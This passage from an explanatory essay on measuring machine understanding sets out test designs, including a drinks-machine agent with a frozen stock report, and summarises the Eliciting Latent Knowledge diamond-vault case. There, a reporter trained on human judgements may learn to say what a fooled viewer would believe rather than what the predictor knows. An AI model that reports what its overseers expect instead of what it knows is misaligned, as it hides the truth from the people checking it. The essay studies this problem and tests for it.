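Chen and colleagues don't endorse a single account of understanding. They think it comes in degrees and in several kinds, so people who discuss it should specify the system, the subject and the kind they mean. A system's history may also matter for some purposes. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with another patient, Alex B., whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks it understands only Alex is counting its history as well as its present abilities. Being this specific prevents many misunderstandings, but somebody still has to decide which kinds of understanding an agent needs before it may run a shop or treat a patient.

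### What each kind of test can establish

The three claims about a system's internals are narrower than the question of whether it understands, and some tests are more relevant to them than others.

| Test | No model at all | A model of the readings only | A model of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | A high score leaves this open, unless the tasks are too varied for fixed rules | Leaves this open | A high score fits this, but often fits the other two equally well |
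| Changed conditions | Success counts against this if no fixed rule covers the new conditions | Leaves this open if the readings stay accurate | Success is weak support, and failure may only mean that the model is incomplete |
| Separated indicator | Leaves this open, because a fixed rule could use another indicator | Success rules out dependence on that one indicator | Support grows with each indicator that researchers separate |
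| Faulty instrument | Noticing an unfamiliar fault counts against this | Noticing the fault fits this, but a correct estimate of the target counts against it | A correct estimate followed by the right action is good support |
| Probe with intervention | A predicted change in behaviour counts strongly against this | Leaves this open if the reading and the target always agreed | Good support if the internal state follows the target when the two differ |

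In a faulty-instrument test, one of the system's sources of information stops working during a task. The system must notice the fault, work out the true state of things from other evidence, and act on it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes similar tests for agents built on language models. Testers would put errors into the outputs of an agent's tools and check whether it changes its plan, and whether it notices when two tools contradict each other. These tests are so far only a proposal, and Upreti and colleagues say that their measures leave open whether such agents understand.

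The agent that runs the drinks machine has to order cola when fewer than six cans are left. On Monday morning the stock report correctly shows 14 cans. Then the program that writes the report breaks, so it shows 14 every morning. The agent still receives a list of each day's sales, which shows four cans sold on Monday and four on Tuesday. Somebody has also taken three cans without paying. On Wednesday morning the agent gets a photograph of the shelf, which shows that three cans remain.

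An agent that only follows the rule "order when the report is below six" sees 14 and does nothing. An agent with a model of the report expected the figure to fall to ten and then to six, so it can conclude that the report is broken and knows that a working one would show six. That isn't below the threshold, so it doesn't order either. An agent that keeps track of the cans themselves concludes that three are left and orders more.

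The testers can also ask each agent what the report ought to say and how many cans there are. The first agent would answer 14 to both questions, and the second would answer six to both. The third would answer that the report ought to say six but that there are three cans. If an agent gives the same answers as the third but orders nothing, it has a good estimate of the number of cans but doesn't use it. Upreti and colleagues report that language models sometimes have signals about their own reliability and don't act on them.

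A second run checks for false alarms. The office closes for two days, nobody buys anything, and the report repeats 14 because there are still 14 cans. An agent that had learned to order whenever a figure repeats would place a needless order. An agent that ordered at random would get both runs right a quarter of the time, so the testers should repeat them with other products and other faults. The faults should also be new to the agent, since its developers may have trained it to deal with frozen reports. If the agent fails, the testers should check that it can count the cans in the photograph and that nobody has instructed it to trust the report.

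### A diamond on camera

This test requires somebody to know how many cans there are. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case in which the testers don't know the truth. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people prefer the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the video would see only a diamond, while the predictor might have information about the theft, because predicting the video well can require keeping track of what happens in the vault.

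To find out whether the diamond is still there, developers could train a second part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer such questions from the predictor's internal states, and reward it whenever its answer matches what people believe. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when a trick has fooled everyone. If the training data include such a trick, training favours the second reporter, just as it favoured agreement with raters who shared a misconception.

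Developers can stage some thefts and reward the reporter for describing them correctly. This would eliminate a reporter that is fooled by the tricks used in those thefts, but another could pass by predicting what a person who knows about the tricks would believe. Developers could also favour the simpler of two reporters. But if the predictor represents the vault very differently from how we do, translating its states into our terms may be more complicated than predicting what a person would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described how each of many such remedies might fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so a remedy they rejected may still work in practice.

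Probes have the same problem. A probe trained on people's judgements of whether the diamond is there may find a state that represents the diamond or one that represents what people will think, and intervening on that state may not show which it is.

A wrong answer about the diamond therefore doesn't prove that the system lacks a model of it, because the system may have one that its answers don't express. A right answer could come from either reporter. Similarly, the drinks-machine agent might say "three cans" because it has worked out what its owner would conclude from the photograph. The testers could discover this only on a day when the photograph is misleading, the agent has evidence that it is, and the testers know the true number.
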